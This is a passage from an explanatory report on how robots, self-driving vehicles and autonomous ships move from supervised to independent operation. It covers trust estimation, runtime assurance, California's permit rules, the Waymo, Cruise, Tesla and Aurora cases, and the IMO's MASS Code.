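Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, used a Beta score to estimate trust in a real robot arm that carried a tile around an obstacle. The score changed at each of 20 steps in a task, instead of only at the end. A reward between −1 and 1 measured how closely the robot's movement matched human demonstrations. In simplified form, the updates were:

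- after a good step, a = discounted earlier a + 3.79 × reward
- after a bad step, b = discounted earlier b + 4.54 × e^(size of reward)

A bad step with a reward of −0.5 therefore added about four times as much to b as a good step with a reward of 0.5 added to a. The fitted weights match a common finding that failures affect trust more than successes do.

Over five test runs, the score's average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for a version that updated only after each task. The test had only one participant, so the result may not hold for anyone else. He reported "moderate distrust" after both of the first two runs, even though the robot had succeeded, probably because earlier failures still influenced him. A score that reflects this distrust is correct as a model of human trust, but it would be a poor measure of how well the robot had just worked.

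Dagdanov and colleagues acknowledge that their model's confidence increases with every step, which would be a serious flaw in a reliability score. Five successful tasks of 20 steps each would give a lower bound of 0.97 if every step counted as a separate success, but only 0.61 if each task counted once. Successive steps of one movement are not independent trials, so a safety score should count whole tasks.

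Another approach measures how people move around robots. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a 2024 experiment in which 22 people each worked with two rovers in an area of about 200 square metres. An ultrasound system tracked everyone's movements, and in one condition the researchers interrupted communication with the rovers. One participant said of the interruption, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." Changes in people's trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the rover they used most.

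Webb and Hunt suggest that a loss of this synchrony could give early warning that trust is falling. Such a loss could prompt a useful check of the radio link, but it would not show whether the rover was more likely to drive into someone.

They also point out that the trust a task requires can change while the person's trust stays the same. A rover good enough to map an empty building may not be good enough to move among civilians. If trust falls short of what the task requires, they recommend giving the human more control, under conditions the team agreed on before the mission. They also recommend that robots warn people who trust them too much. A human-trust score is most useful alongside a reliability score, because the difference between them shows whether the operator needs a warning about the robot's limits or evidence of what it can do.

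### Trust readiness levels for space systems

Hobbs and colleagues, a group from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, present two nine-level scales for autonomous spacecraft, one for the technical readiness of the autonomy and one for trust in it. A mismatch between the two is either overconfidence in an unready system or underconfidence in a ready one.

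| Trust readiness level | Who finds the system's performance acceptable or understandable |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Its designer |
| 3–4 | A tester, at level 4 in several conditions that include likely errors |
| 5–7 | An operator, first in simulation, then in a relevant environment and finally in real operation |
| 8 | An operator, in several conditions that include known causes of error |
| 9 | The whole community of operators, in the same range of conditions |

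The levels describe progress through a development programme, so they can't set a spacecraft's autonomy from minute to minute. They also lack numerical thresholds, and Hobbs and colleagues expect further research to refine them. They are useful mainly because they require operators to see the system in conditions that cause errors, since an operator who has watched only perfect dockings won't know what a bad one looks like. Even level 9 means only that people accept the system, so the group kept technical readiness on a separate scale.

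### Runtime assurance

A reliability score changes after a task has ended, which is too late to prevent a collision. With *runtime assurance*, a monitor repeatedly checks during the task whether the robot is about to break a safety condition. If so, it switches control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. The classic version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. ASTM International's F3269 standard applies the same idea to aircraft with functions too complex to verify completely.

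The pallet truck could use a complex AI system to choose its path and a simple controller that only brakes. Suppose it travels at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 m/s², and detection and braking together have a delay of 0.3 seconds. Its stopping distance is

1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5² / (2 × 1) = 1.6 metres.

The monitor has to start the brakes before a person standing in the truck's path is closer than that. If the person is walking towards the truck at the same speed, she covers another 2.7 metres in the 1.8 seconds the truck takes to stop, so the monitor has to start the brakes when she is at least 4.3 metres away. The truck's history doesn't affect this distance, so a truck with a trust score of 0.999 must brake at the same distance as one with a score of 0.9.

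NASA's Curiosity rover has a basic form of this protection. Hobbs and colleagues report that its software checks the rover's condition eight times a second as it drives, and stops it if any value, such as tilt, is outside its limits. They also suggest runtime assurance for a satellite that a neural network controls during docking, since engineers can't fully inspect how the network makes its decisions.

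| | Reliability score | Runtime assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Past results | The robot's current state and a model of its motion |
| Reacts | After one or more tasks | Within a fraction of a second |
| Best at finding | Gradual decline | An immediate, known danger |
| Misses | Situations with no record | Dangers that nobody specified |

Runtime assurance has its own weak points. If the monitor uses the same dirty scanner as the AI system, neither will detect the person. The simple controller also has to be safe in the situation where it takes over, and braking would not help a truck already sliding on oil. The monitor needs hysteresis too, or the truck may lurch as control passes back and forth at the edge of the safe distance.

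These faults are easier to test for than a score's faults. Engineers can put a dummy in the aisle and measure where the truck stops, but they can't use a score of 0.95 to predict what will happen at any particular crossing. The monitor is better for preventing injuries, while the score is more useful for finding problems the monitor can't detect, such as a truck that needs help more often each week.

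### What a score may decide alone

A reliability score may lower the autonomy level without human approval. If the score is wrong, it usually wastes only an operator's time. Since the score changes between crossings, the truck can finish its task and park before the new level takes effect. It should then stay parked until someone acknowledges the duty to watch it. A fall in estimated human trust can also justify closer supervision, even if the robot's record looks good, because the operator may have noticed something the sensors missed.

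A rising score should only inform the decision to raise the level. Reaching the upper threshold can make conditional autonomy available again, but the operator has to accept the duty to stand by before the truck uses it. She also needs to know why the level fell. If the cause was a dirty scanner, it still needs cleaning, even after 55 easy crossings. A long period of high scores can be part of the evidence for a promotion, but the promotion still needs a sign-off.

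A high score should never loosen the monitor's limits. A truck's stopping distance depends on its speed and brakes, not its record of successful crossings. A truck with an excellent record should therefore keep the same distance from people, even if a manager wants it to pass closer to make more deliveries per hour.

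## How have road vehicles moved from supervised to driverless operation?

California requires companies to test self-driving cars with a safety driver, and then without one, before offering them to the public. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) opened the first stage in September 2014 and the second in April 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). The DMV adopted stricter rules on 28 April 2026, according to its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Texas, by contrast, long let companies remove the driver without a state permit. Tesla and the self-driving truck company Aurora both first removed the driver there.

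### California's three permits

| Permit | Who is in the driver's seat | Miles needed first, light vehicle | Miles needed first, heavy vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised testing | A trained test driver | None | None |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 with a test driver | 500,000 with a test driver |
| Driverless deployment | Nobody | 50,000 more without a driver | 500,000 more without a driver |

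Deployment means any use outside a testing programme, such as a taxi service. A heavy vehicle has a maximum loaded weight of at least 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). Because a level 3 car always has a driver, California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* lets its maker go straight from 50,000 supervised miles to deployment.

A mile counts toward the required total only if the software is driving on a public road, which excludes simulation, test tracks and shadow mode. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* also requires the miles to extend "throughout the operational design domain", but doesn't specify how many must be at night or in rain, so a company could collect 49,000 easy miles and 1,000 hard ones. Miles driven with driver-assistance features don't count either, because California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a late draft of the rules, defines an autonomous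 vehicle as one designed for J3016 level 3 or above.

The miles don't have to be free of crashes or interventions. The company reports what went wrong, and the DMV decides how much it matters. Even 50,000 miles without a crash can't establish that a car is as safe as a human driver. By the 3/n formula, a truck that has driven 500,000 miles without a crash could still crash as often as once every 167,000 miles.

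Truck companies may drive up to 400,000 of each required 500,000 miles in other states, if the conditions are the same or comparable. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes comparable conditions as similar in features such as road type, speed, climate, signs and markings. Car companies can't count miles from other states. This difference is defensible because motorways vary less from state to state than city streets do, but it means that an experienced taxi company has to start its count again in California.

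### What companies have to report

California used to require companies to report every disengagement, but the DMV has dropped that requirement because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". A company applying for a driverless permit must now report system failures, crashes and certain braking events. A system failure is a malfunction that prevents the software from driving reliably, and it counts if the test driver takes over in response.

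This removes many harmless events from the record, such as a driver taking over as a precaution. It also gives the company more discretion. If a driver brakes because the car seems not to have noticed a cyclist, the company has to decide whether the software malfunctioned or the driver was merely cautious. Companies had lobbied for the new measure, and the DMV will need to check how they apply it.

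Each application must also describe the company's safety case, covering faulty equipment, hazards that arise when everything works as designed, cybersecurity, daily operations and risks specific to AI. The draft rules list 14 topics, including how the company investigates incidents and the longest communication delay between a car and its remote staff. The DMV can consult outside experts, but it asks for a description of the evidence rather than all of it, so a reviewer who doubts a claim will have to ask for more.

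In addition to the miles and the safety case, a deployment permit requires the DMV to be satisfied that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk" of an accident, injury or death. The law firm Covington notes that the rules don't define this term. Testing permits last two years, but a deployment permit remains valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up, so it is up to the DMV to notice when the original evidence has become outdated.

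### What happens after a major change

Seven kinds of change need a new approval:

- a different J3016 level
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new geographic area
- different days or hours of operation
- the removal of a restriction, such as a ban on driving in fog
- a new make or model of vehicle

Each new set of conditions requires a revised safety case and another 25,000 miles for a light vehicle, or 250,000 for a heavy one. A company with only a driverless testing permit must collect those miles with a safety driver, but its existing permission continues. A company that has reached deployment can collect them with or without a safety driver.

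The list does not include software updates, so a company can retrain its pedestrian detection system without driving any of the 25,000 miles it would need to add Sundays to its timetable. The DMV had proposed that companies send it a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change, but dropped the idea after companies objected that "material" was unclear and the paperwork would be burdensome. The DMV can still request the safety case at any time, but it may not know when a change has given it reason to.

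Fleet growth isn't on the list either. The draft calls for the safety case to describe the expected fleet size, but a company could go from 20 cars to 2,000 without driving any more test miles. As the confidence-horizon calculations showed, the faster a fleet grows, the sooner the existing evidence is no longer enough to support confidence in its safety.

The speed rule is also loose. An increase from 30 mph to 45 mph would not trigger the requirement, although a car at 45 mph has 2.25 times as much kinetic energy in a collision.

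### Separate permits for carrying passengers

A DMV permit allows a vehicle onto the road, but a robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. The DMV's new rules leave the CPUC's requirements unchanged. The CPUC has pilot and deployment programmes, each with one version for cars with a driver and another for cars without. Companies can charge fares only under the deployment programmes.

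The DMV must judge whether a car can recognise a red light, while the CPUC also considers what happens to a passenger who feels ill or gets out in a dangerous place. In August 2023 the CPUC voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars were obstructing fire crews.

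### How Waymo removed its drivers

Waymo usually has its own employees ride in driverless cars before it admits the public, and it has done so both in new cities and on motorways.

| Where | Employees ride without a driver | Public rides without a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix suburbs | Late 2017 | October 2020 |
| San Francisco | March 2022 | Open to everyone from June 2024 |
| Motorways | January 2024, in Phoenix | November 2025, in three metropolitan areas |

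Selected members of the public rode without a driver in Phoenix and San Francisco before the dates in the last column. Employees are useful first passengers because they know how to report a fault and have accepted the risk as part of a test. But they don't fully represent the public, because they are less likely to leave a door open or panic when the car stops.

When Waymo opened its Phoenix service in October 2020, it published data from 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019 and 65,000 miles without them. The cars had been in 18 collisions or other contacts. Engineers simulated what would have happened if the drivers had not intervened and found another 29 that would have occurred, more than half of the total.

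Waymo itself decided when to remove the driver in Phoenix, after an internal safety review. Arizona required companies to certify that they met certain conditions, but it didn't assess their safety cases. In California, the DMV and the CPUC also had to approve driverless operation. Waymo received the state's first driverless testing permit in October 2018, for a group of Silicon Valley towns, but didn't begin driverless rides for employees in San Francisco until 2022, so the permit system can't explain most of that delay.

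Since these decisions, Waymo has built up a much larger record, including crash rates well below those of human drivers. But it had a different kind of failure on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but many requested confirmation from remote staff. With hundreds of junctions dark at once, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended its service until the next day.

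### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

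The most serious mistake was in the fallback, which was to pull out of traffic. That is sensible after a scrape with another car but extremely dangerous when a person is under the vehicle. Cruise had reported about five million driverless miles by then, a hundred times California's minimum. Even so many miles are poor evidence about a manoeuvre that a car almost never needs, so a safety case has to include deliberate tests of it.

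The next day Cruise met officials from the city, the DMV and the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. According to an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, the company's representatives intended to play a video of the whole event instead of describing it. They did not tell the officials that the car had dragged the woman. In several meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the full video clearly. Cruise gave journalists an account that left out the dragging.

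The DMV said that it had seen the video only up to the first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. It received the complete video on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video at the first meeting. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence of a deliberate plan to deceive regulators, but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Whichever account is correct, Cruise knew about the dragging, the most important fact about the crash, and failed to mention it.

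On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, concluding that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers without a driver. Cruise kept its permit for supervised testing, so the DMV had demoted the company without banning it from the road. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operation throughout the United States, and in November it paused supervised driving too. It recalled 950 cars to correct how the software responded after a collision.

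| Date | What followed |
|---|---|
| November and December 2023 | The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other leaders and about a quarter of its staff |
| April and May 2024 | Cruise returned to Phoenix, first with people driving and then with safety drivers supervising the software |
| September 2024 | It planned to return to the San Francisco Bay Area with a few cars, starting with human drivers |
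| November 2024 | It admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine |
| December 2024 | General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business |

Cruise never carried the public without a driver again. It was still trying to return to driverless service through supervised operation when General Motors ended the business for commercial reasons, saying that building it up would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. The crash had made that work slower and more expensive.

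### California's power to restrict a permit

Two months before the crash, a Cruise car had collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, and Cruise agreed. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can order such a restriction. It can reduce the number of cars, the area or the hours, forbid driving in certain weather, or require a test driver in the car again.

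These partial restrictions are useful because a regulator may hesitate to shut down a whole service over one problem. If cars drive poorly only in fog, the DMV can keep them off the road in fog. It can act immediately if a company has misrepresented the safety of its driving system, or if it finds an imminent hazard, which the draft rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. Otherwise, the rules provide for 30 days' notice before the DMV restricts, suspends or revokes a deployment permit for reasons such as misleading information.

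A company has five days to request a hearing on an immediate restriction, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force until then. To have it lifted, the company must satisfy the DMV that it has dealt with the cause. The rules don't automatically require new test miles, even after a suspension. That is reasonable for a mistake in a map, but after a faulty response to a crash, like Cruise's, the DMV should ask for tests of the corrected software before it lets the company run cars without a driver again.

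### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025, with a small number of cars and invited customers. An employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car. Later that year, Tesla moved these employees to the driver's seat for journeys that included motorways. Reducing the system's autonomy in these harder conditions was sensible, since a person in the passenger seat has no pedals and is badly placed to steer.

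On 22 January 2026, Tesla began offering some rides with no employee in the car. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, said Tesla was starting with a few such cars among a larger fleet with human monitors and would increase their share over time. Starting small limits the harm from an undiscovered fault if the company waits for results before adding more cars. Tesla did not publish its criteria for increasing the share.

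Tesla's public evidence for removing the monitors from its robotaxis consisted mainly of crash rates for customers who use its driver-assistance system. Those customers supervise the car, so the rates can't show how it would perform alone. Tesla also asked NHTSA to keep its descriptions of robotaxi crashes confidential, which made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the software had been at fault. Tesla could make the decision itself because Texas did not have to approve the evidence first. A Texas law passed in 2025 introduced a state authorisation for driverless vehicles, but the authorisation relies largely on statements by the company.

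### Aurora's observer

Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver at the end of April 2025. It had spent four years carrying customers' goods on supervised trips, covering about three million miles. It also published a summary of its safety case. The company had planned to start in late 2024 but postponed because it had not finished validation.

In May 2025, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat of its driverless trucks. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, said the truck maker PACCAR had requested this because the vehicles contained prototype parts. Aurora said that the observer would not drive, that its system did not need one, and that the truck would still handle its own failures. The truck's autonomy level is unchanged if the observer has no duty to watch or respond. But if the observer is expected to step in when a prototype part fails, the truck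 is operating under supervision, and its miles are weaker evidence of what it can do alone.

The episode shows that a vehicle's manufacturer may have a veto, even after the software developer has signed its own safety case. PACCAR had its own reputation and liability to consider. Aurora kept the observers as it added routes, and in late 2025 it said it planned to run trucks from another manufacturer, International, without observers during 2026.

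California excluded heavy driverless trucks until April 2026. Texas and Arizona already had rules for testing and deploying them, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. California's governor vetoed a bill against such trucks in 2023, and the DMV then worked on rules to admit them (Mishra, 2026). Aurora welcomed the change, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026). Its Texas miles could count towards a permit if the roads there are comparable, but it would still have to drive at least 100,000 supervised miles in California before removing the driver. The California Teamsters, a union for truck drivers, have threatened legal action against the rules, according to Covington.

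### Conditional autonomy in private cars

Private buyers have had much less access to automation that lets them stop watching the road. Mercedes-Benz received the first approval under UN Regulation 157 in December 2021 and began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in May 2022. It worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited it to traffic jams. California gave Mercedes a deployment permit in June 2023 for certain motorways in daylight, at up to 40 mph. In December 2024 the German authority raised its limit to 95 km/h, but only in the right-hand lane with another vehicle ahead.

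BMW introduced a similar system in its 7 Series in Germany in March 2024. It also worked only up to 60 km/h, but it could be used in the dark. BMW charged €6,000 for it, so a buyer who spent 50 hours a year in suitable traffic jams and kept the car for four years would have paid €30 for each hour they could look away from the road.

In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot, its level 3 system, out of the updated S-Class because of low demand and high costs. Mercedes turned to a level 2 system that also drives on city streets but requires constant supervision. It said it was still developing a level 3 system that works at higher speeds for later in the decade. BMW was also reported in early 2026 to be dropping its level 3 option from the updated 7 Series.

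This division of responsibility creates a commercial problem for level 3 cars. A level 3 car has to drive safely while the driver looks away, so it needs backup brakes and steering and better sensors, and the manufacturer takes on more liability. A level 2 car can operate in many more places because the driver is supposed to catch its mistakes, so it looks more capable to customers even though the manufacturer promises less.

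China approved its first two level 3 cars in December 2025. A Changan model could drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congestion on certain roads in Chongqing, and an Arcfox model at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. The permission applied to fleets run by designated companies, not to private owners. The authorities could therefore observe conditional autonomy with drivers whom a company could train and monitor. These drivers' behavior is a poor guide to the public's, so a successful fleet trial would only partly support selling the cars to the public.

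### What sets the pace

California's 50,000-mile requirement is too low to hold back a large company. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it covers that distance in about two hours. Even a newcomer with 20 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need only 25 days. The requirement to test throughout the ODD may take longer, since a company has to wait for fog or heavy rain.

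Safety cases have had more influence, at least at Aurora, which gave up its launch date to complete one. Waymo's long waits between employee and public rides suggest it was looking for more than a minimum number of miles. But both companies also needed time to build cars, hire support staff and raise money, and outsiders can't tell how much each of these contributed to the delays. Nobody yet knows how strictly the DMV will review the safety cases it now requires.

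Tesla, which has run services in both states, shows most clearly that permits matter. When it removed its first monitors in Austin, its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a human in the driver's seat, because it held only a supervised testing permit from the DMV. It had last reported autonomous test miles in California for 2019, and the miles its customers drive with driver assistance don't count toward the required 50,000, so it would have to start almost from zero. That distance is a small obstacle for a company of Tesla's size, but it would also have to report its failures and defend a safety case, neither of which Texas had required.

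Companies have therefore made most of the decisions to remove a driver, while regulators have decided where they could do so. Companies have also put people back in the driver's seat or ended a product for commercial reasons, as PACCAR, General Motors and Mercedes did. These decisions can make the public safer, but they don't replace a safety review, because a manufacturer may withdraw a safe system that doesn't sell and has the same financial reasons to keep an unsafe one that does.

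## How do ships and underwater robots gain autonomy?

A cargo ship on international voyages needs safety certificates from its flag State, the country that registered it. Until 2026, flag States approved autonomous ships case by case, with no international rules written for such ships. The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a voluntary code for cargo ships that took effect on 1 July 2026, gives flag States a common procedure. The IMO has put off the question of passenger ships until it has more experience (Morgan, 2026, *IMO Adopts MASS Code*).

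The Code deals with each function separately, so if software steers the ship while engineers on board run the engines, the Code applies only to navigation.

### When a ship may keep going

The Code uses "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a single system works, and "operational envelope" for the conditions in which the whole ship can operate safely. The envelope covers the sea area, weather, traffic, radio coverage and the division of tasks between people and software. For example, it might limit how many other vessels may be within six nautical miles.

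A ship may still be inside its operational envelope when one of its systems leaves its operational design domain (ODD). For example, a small container ship might use cameras and radar to avoid other vessels, and its envelope might let it continue slowly on radar alone if the cameras leave their ODD.

| Event | State | What the ship does |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and radar both work | Normal operation | Follows its voyage plan |
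| Fog blinds the cameras | *Degraded state* | Slows down and continues on radar |
| The radar fails too | *Fallback state* | Stops, holds its position, sounds fog signals and alerts the operator |
| The engines fail and the ship drifts | Beyond the fallback state | Follows a contingency plan, such as dropping anchor and calling a tug |

The degraded state lets the ship avoid an unnecessary stop, which could itself cause a collision in a busy channel. But the applicant has to work out in advance which combinations of faults the ship can tolerate, and the ship's systems have to detect each fault.

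For each fallback state, the IMO wants the applicant to define how the ship enters it, stays safe in it and recovers from it, and to make all of this testable. The ship may need several independent fallbacks, depending on the risks. For example, holding position relies on the engines, while anchoring relies on the depth of the water. If a ship leaves its envelope without reaching a fallback, the Code calls this an unsafe state.

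### Five steps to approval

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary design development | The applicant describes how the ship will operate, identifies the main risks and drafts the basis for approval |
| 2. Preliminary design approval | The applicant assesses the risks in detail, divides tasks between people and software, and submits a test plan |
| 3. Testing | The applicant tests individual systems, usually runs simulations, and then tests the whole ship |
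| 4. Final approval | The flag State checks the results and the argument that the ship is as safe as a conventional one |
| 5. Operation | Surveyors inspect the ship every year, and the applicant reassesses the risks after relevant changes |

The steps may overlap. The flag State approves the test plan before the full-scale trials, which makes it harder for the applicant to choose favourable tests afterwards. However, the Code lets the applicant update both the plan and the basis for approval after seeing the results. Some updates are necessary because a trial may reveal an unexpected hazard. But if a ship that was supposed to stop within 500 metres needs 600, the applicant might ask for a 600-metre limit. The flag State should keep the original criterion on file, along with the reason for any change.

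The Code covers some changes that California's rules for cars leave out. The IMO calls for another survey after major modifications, which include software updates that may affect a system's stability, security or compatibility. It also gives the example of a control centre on land approved to operate one ship. If the company adds a second, the flag State may need to review the assumptions behind the first approval, because the same operators now have more to do.

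### Working under a provisional certificate

An autonomous ship must go to sea to finish its tests, and it needs a certificate to do that. A *provisional certificate* lets it start operating while the full-scale tests are still under way. Before issuing one, the flag State must have an approved test plan, successful tests of the individual systems and acceptable results from any simulations. The certificate states where the ship may run its tests and the date by which they must end.

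The IMO also expects extra safeguards during the tests, such as a different mode of operation from the final design. For example, a ship designed to sail without a crew could carry a full one for six months while its software navigates a single fjord, with an officer on the bridge ready to take over. As in supervised road tests, the officer's corrections would hide some of the software's mistakes.

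A ship's crew can also mask mechanical problems by fixing them during the trial. If an engineer clears a blocked cooling filter, the navigation record shows no problem, but an uncrewed ship might have lost its engine. The applicant should therefore log repairs as well as interventions on the bridge, and assess whether the ship could have reached a fallback state without each one.

The Code doesn't specify how much sea time the tests must include or how long a provisional certificate may last. According to the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), some delegates were unsure whether the certificate should be issued by the flag State or by the coastal State, whose waters the ship would use. The adopted text gives this role to "the Administration", which in maritime law means the flag State.

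That arrangement is weak if a ship registered in one country runs its tests off the coast of another, because it is the second country's beaches and fishing boats that are at risk. One delegation reaffirmed its right to control the entry of autonomous ships into its waters. A sensible applicant will get the coastal State's agreement before the trial. Singapore's port authority is partnering with the company Ocean Infinity on a trial of autonomous and remote operations, according to CNA's *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations* (2026).

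### The master's duties

Under the Code, every ship has a human master who is responsible for it in every mode of operation. The master may be on board or in a remote operations centre. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one can be responsible for the ship at any moment. The Code doesn't limit how many ships one master may be responsible for.

Under the Code, the master should be on board if anyone else is. This protects the crew, but it doesn't fit well with rescues at sea. The IMO expects ships to have somewhere safe for people they pick up, with a way to contact the remote centre. Read literally, the rule would require an uncrewed ship to have a master on board as soon as it rescued someone, so it needs an exception.

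The master must check and approve a voyage plan before the navigation system can use it, even if the software generated the plan. Any change to the plan also needs approval. The system may follow the route within preset limits, but it must alert the master if conditions require leaving the plan. Each approval covers one voyage and is only as reliable as the master's check. A master who receives a three-week plan with hundreds of waypoints may be tempted to approve it after glancing at the map.

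### Alerts, time and the override

Under the Code, only the operator in charge of a task can acknowledge or silence its alerts, and only at the station that controls the function. Other stations can display a collision alarm, but nobody can silence it from there. The master receives every alert. If nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, a second alarm sounds at the control stations and throughout the ship.

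This design makes it more likely that the acknowledgment comes from someone who can act on it. The IMO also wants few alerts, with no more than one per situation where practicable. A station that handles several ships has to sort its alerts by ship and let the operator pass some ships to a colleague.

Before taking control, an operator must have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation. The UN rules for automated lane keeping give a driver at least ten seconds to take over, but the Code sets no figure. At 12 knots, a ship travels about 370 metres in one minute and 1.1 kilometres in three, so a flag State that assumes a one-minute handover will approve a very different design from one that assumes three minutes. There have still been too few handover trials on small vessels to establish a figure.

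The operator also needs an override that is simple, takes effect immediately and doesn't depend on the system it overrides. If the navigation software freezes, a stop command that passes through it won't work. The override is for emergencies, when even an operator who knows only that the ship must stop can help.

An operator on land can use the override only while the radio or satellite link is working. The Code therefore requires a backup for any single communications failure, and a plan for losing contact that includes a fallback state where necessary. During a transfer, only one location can have control at a time, and both the ship and the remote centre must show which one has it.

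### Must someone always be ready to take over?

Paragraph 8.7.2 of the Code states that operating a ship without any human interaction "has limitations", so the crew or remote operators responsible for the ship should "always be able and prepared to take over" without risk to the outcome of the task.

Read literally, the IMO's Code permits conditional autonomy at most, because it requires a person to be ready to take over even if the ship can handle all its foreseeable failures. Yet the IMO defines "autonomous" as able to determine control actions without human intervention, and it requires ships to have fallback states of their own.

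Read strictly, "prepared" means that someone follows each ship's progress continuously, which saves little labour compared with having an officer on the bridge. People are also bad at staying alert for weeks while almost nothing happens. A looser reading would let an operator do other work as long as she could take over before the ship's fallback stopped being safe. If a ship can safely hold its position for an hour, for example, she might need to be ready within 20 minutes.

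The looser reading is both safer and cheaper if the applicant has tested the fallback. It requires the applicant to show how long the ship can operate without human help, whereas the strict reading may encourage applicants to count a bored operator as a safeguard. Neither reading can guarantee a takeover "without risk", because an operator who takes control in a storm may make things worse.

Caution is reasonable because few ships have operated without a crew and one grounded tanker can pollute a long stretch of coast. The paragraph also suits the industry's current plans. Kei (2026) writes in *MASS Momentum* that attention has moved from fully unmanned ships to a range of supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operations. Kei is a vice president at ABS, an American organisation that sets technical rules for ships and inspects them.

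### What the Code leaves open

The general standard is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", and the applicant and the flag State agree on how to judge it. The Code doesn't contain:

- a maximum rate of failures or collisions
- a minimum number of hours or miles under test
- a time limit for taking control
- a maximum number of ships per operator
- a rule that suspends autonomous operation after an accident

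This allows for different kinds of ship, since a coastal barge and an ocean-going tanker need different tests. But two flag States can require very different evidence, and an owner can choose where to register a ship. When a ship changes flag, its certificate lapses and the new flag State must satisfy itself that the ship complies. That check is useful only if the State has the expertise, and several delegations at the IMO pointed out that many developing countries still lack it.

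A numerical limit would be hard to verify anyway. If conventional ships of one type had a serious collision or grounding once every 50 years of operation (an invented figure), the 3/n formula means an autonomous design would need 150 ship-years without one to show that it is at least as safe. Japan's current project, with four vessels, would need more than 37 years to accumulate that many. Flag States will therefore have to rely on tests of particular dangers, such as a failed radar or a crossing ferry, and on evidence from other countries.

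The IMO plans to collect that evidence in an *experience-building phase* before it makes the rules mandatory. In May 2026 its safety committee agreed to hold the phase, but the working group ran out of time to discuss how to run it. The committee invited proposals for its next session, in December 2026, and IMO (2026) lists developing a framework as the task for that session. Japan has proposed a standard feedback form, which would help because records from different ships can't be pooled if each ship defines an intervention differently.

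The IMO aims to adopt the mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. According to the IMO, several delegations called this timeline unrealistic and suggested 2036. The later date would allow more time to learn from ships in service but leave the rules voluntary for longer. The IMO could reduce that drawback by first making binding the parts that need little new evidence, such as the single master and the independent override.

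### Yara Birkeland

The best-known attempt to promote a cargo ship in stages involves the Yara Birkeland, an electric container ship that carries fertiliser along the Norwegian coast. Its owner, the fertiliser company Yara, announced the project in 2017 with the technology company Kongsberg. They planned to sail the ship with a crew in 2018, by remote control in 2019 and autonomously from 2020.

The ship made its first voyage in November 2021 and entered commercial service in spring 2022, with a crew on board. Yara then planned two years of trials before autonomous operation. When those two years ended in 2024, the ship still had a crew.

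The main route, from Yara's factory at Herøya to the port of Brevik, is only about seven nautical miles long and lies in sheltered water where a traffic centre monitors shipping. Even this narrow ODD was not enough to get the ship promoted quickly. Some of the delay was unrelated to navigation, since Yara paused the project during the pandemic and had trouble automating the work on shore. Outsiders can't tell how much of the rest came from missing safety evidence.

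Yara also had little to lose by waiting to remove the crew. Running costs would be lower without a crew, but a main purpose of the ship was to replace about 40,000 diesel truck journeys a year, and it can deliver that environmental benefit with people on board.

The early design included a detachable bridge, which a crane would lift off once the ship was ready to sail by itself. Removing the bridge would make it much harder to demote the ship if the software later proved unreliable, because an officer sent back on board would have nowhere to steer from. An owner should keep the bridge until the ship has a long uncrewed record, even though it takes up space and adds weight.

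### Class notations

Classification societies are private organisations that write technical rules for ships and check that ships follow them. Many flag States also authorise them to issue certificates. A society records a ship's special features as *notations*, short codes attached to its class.

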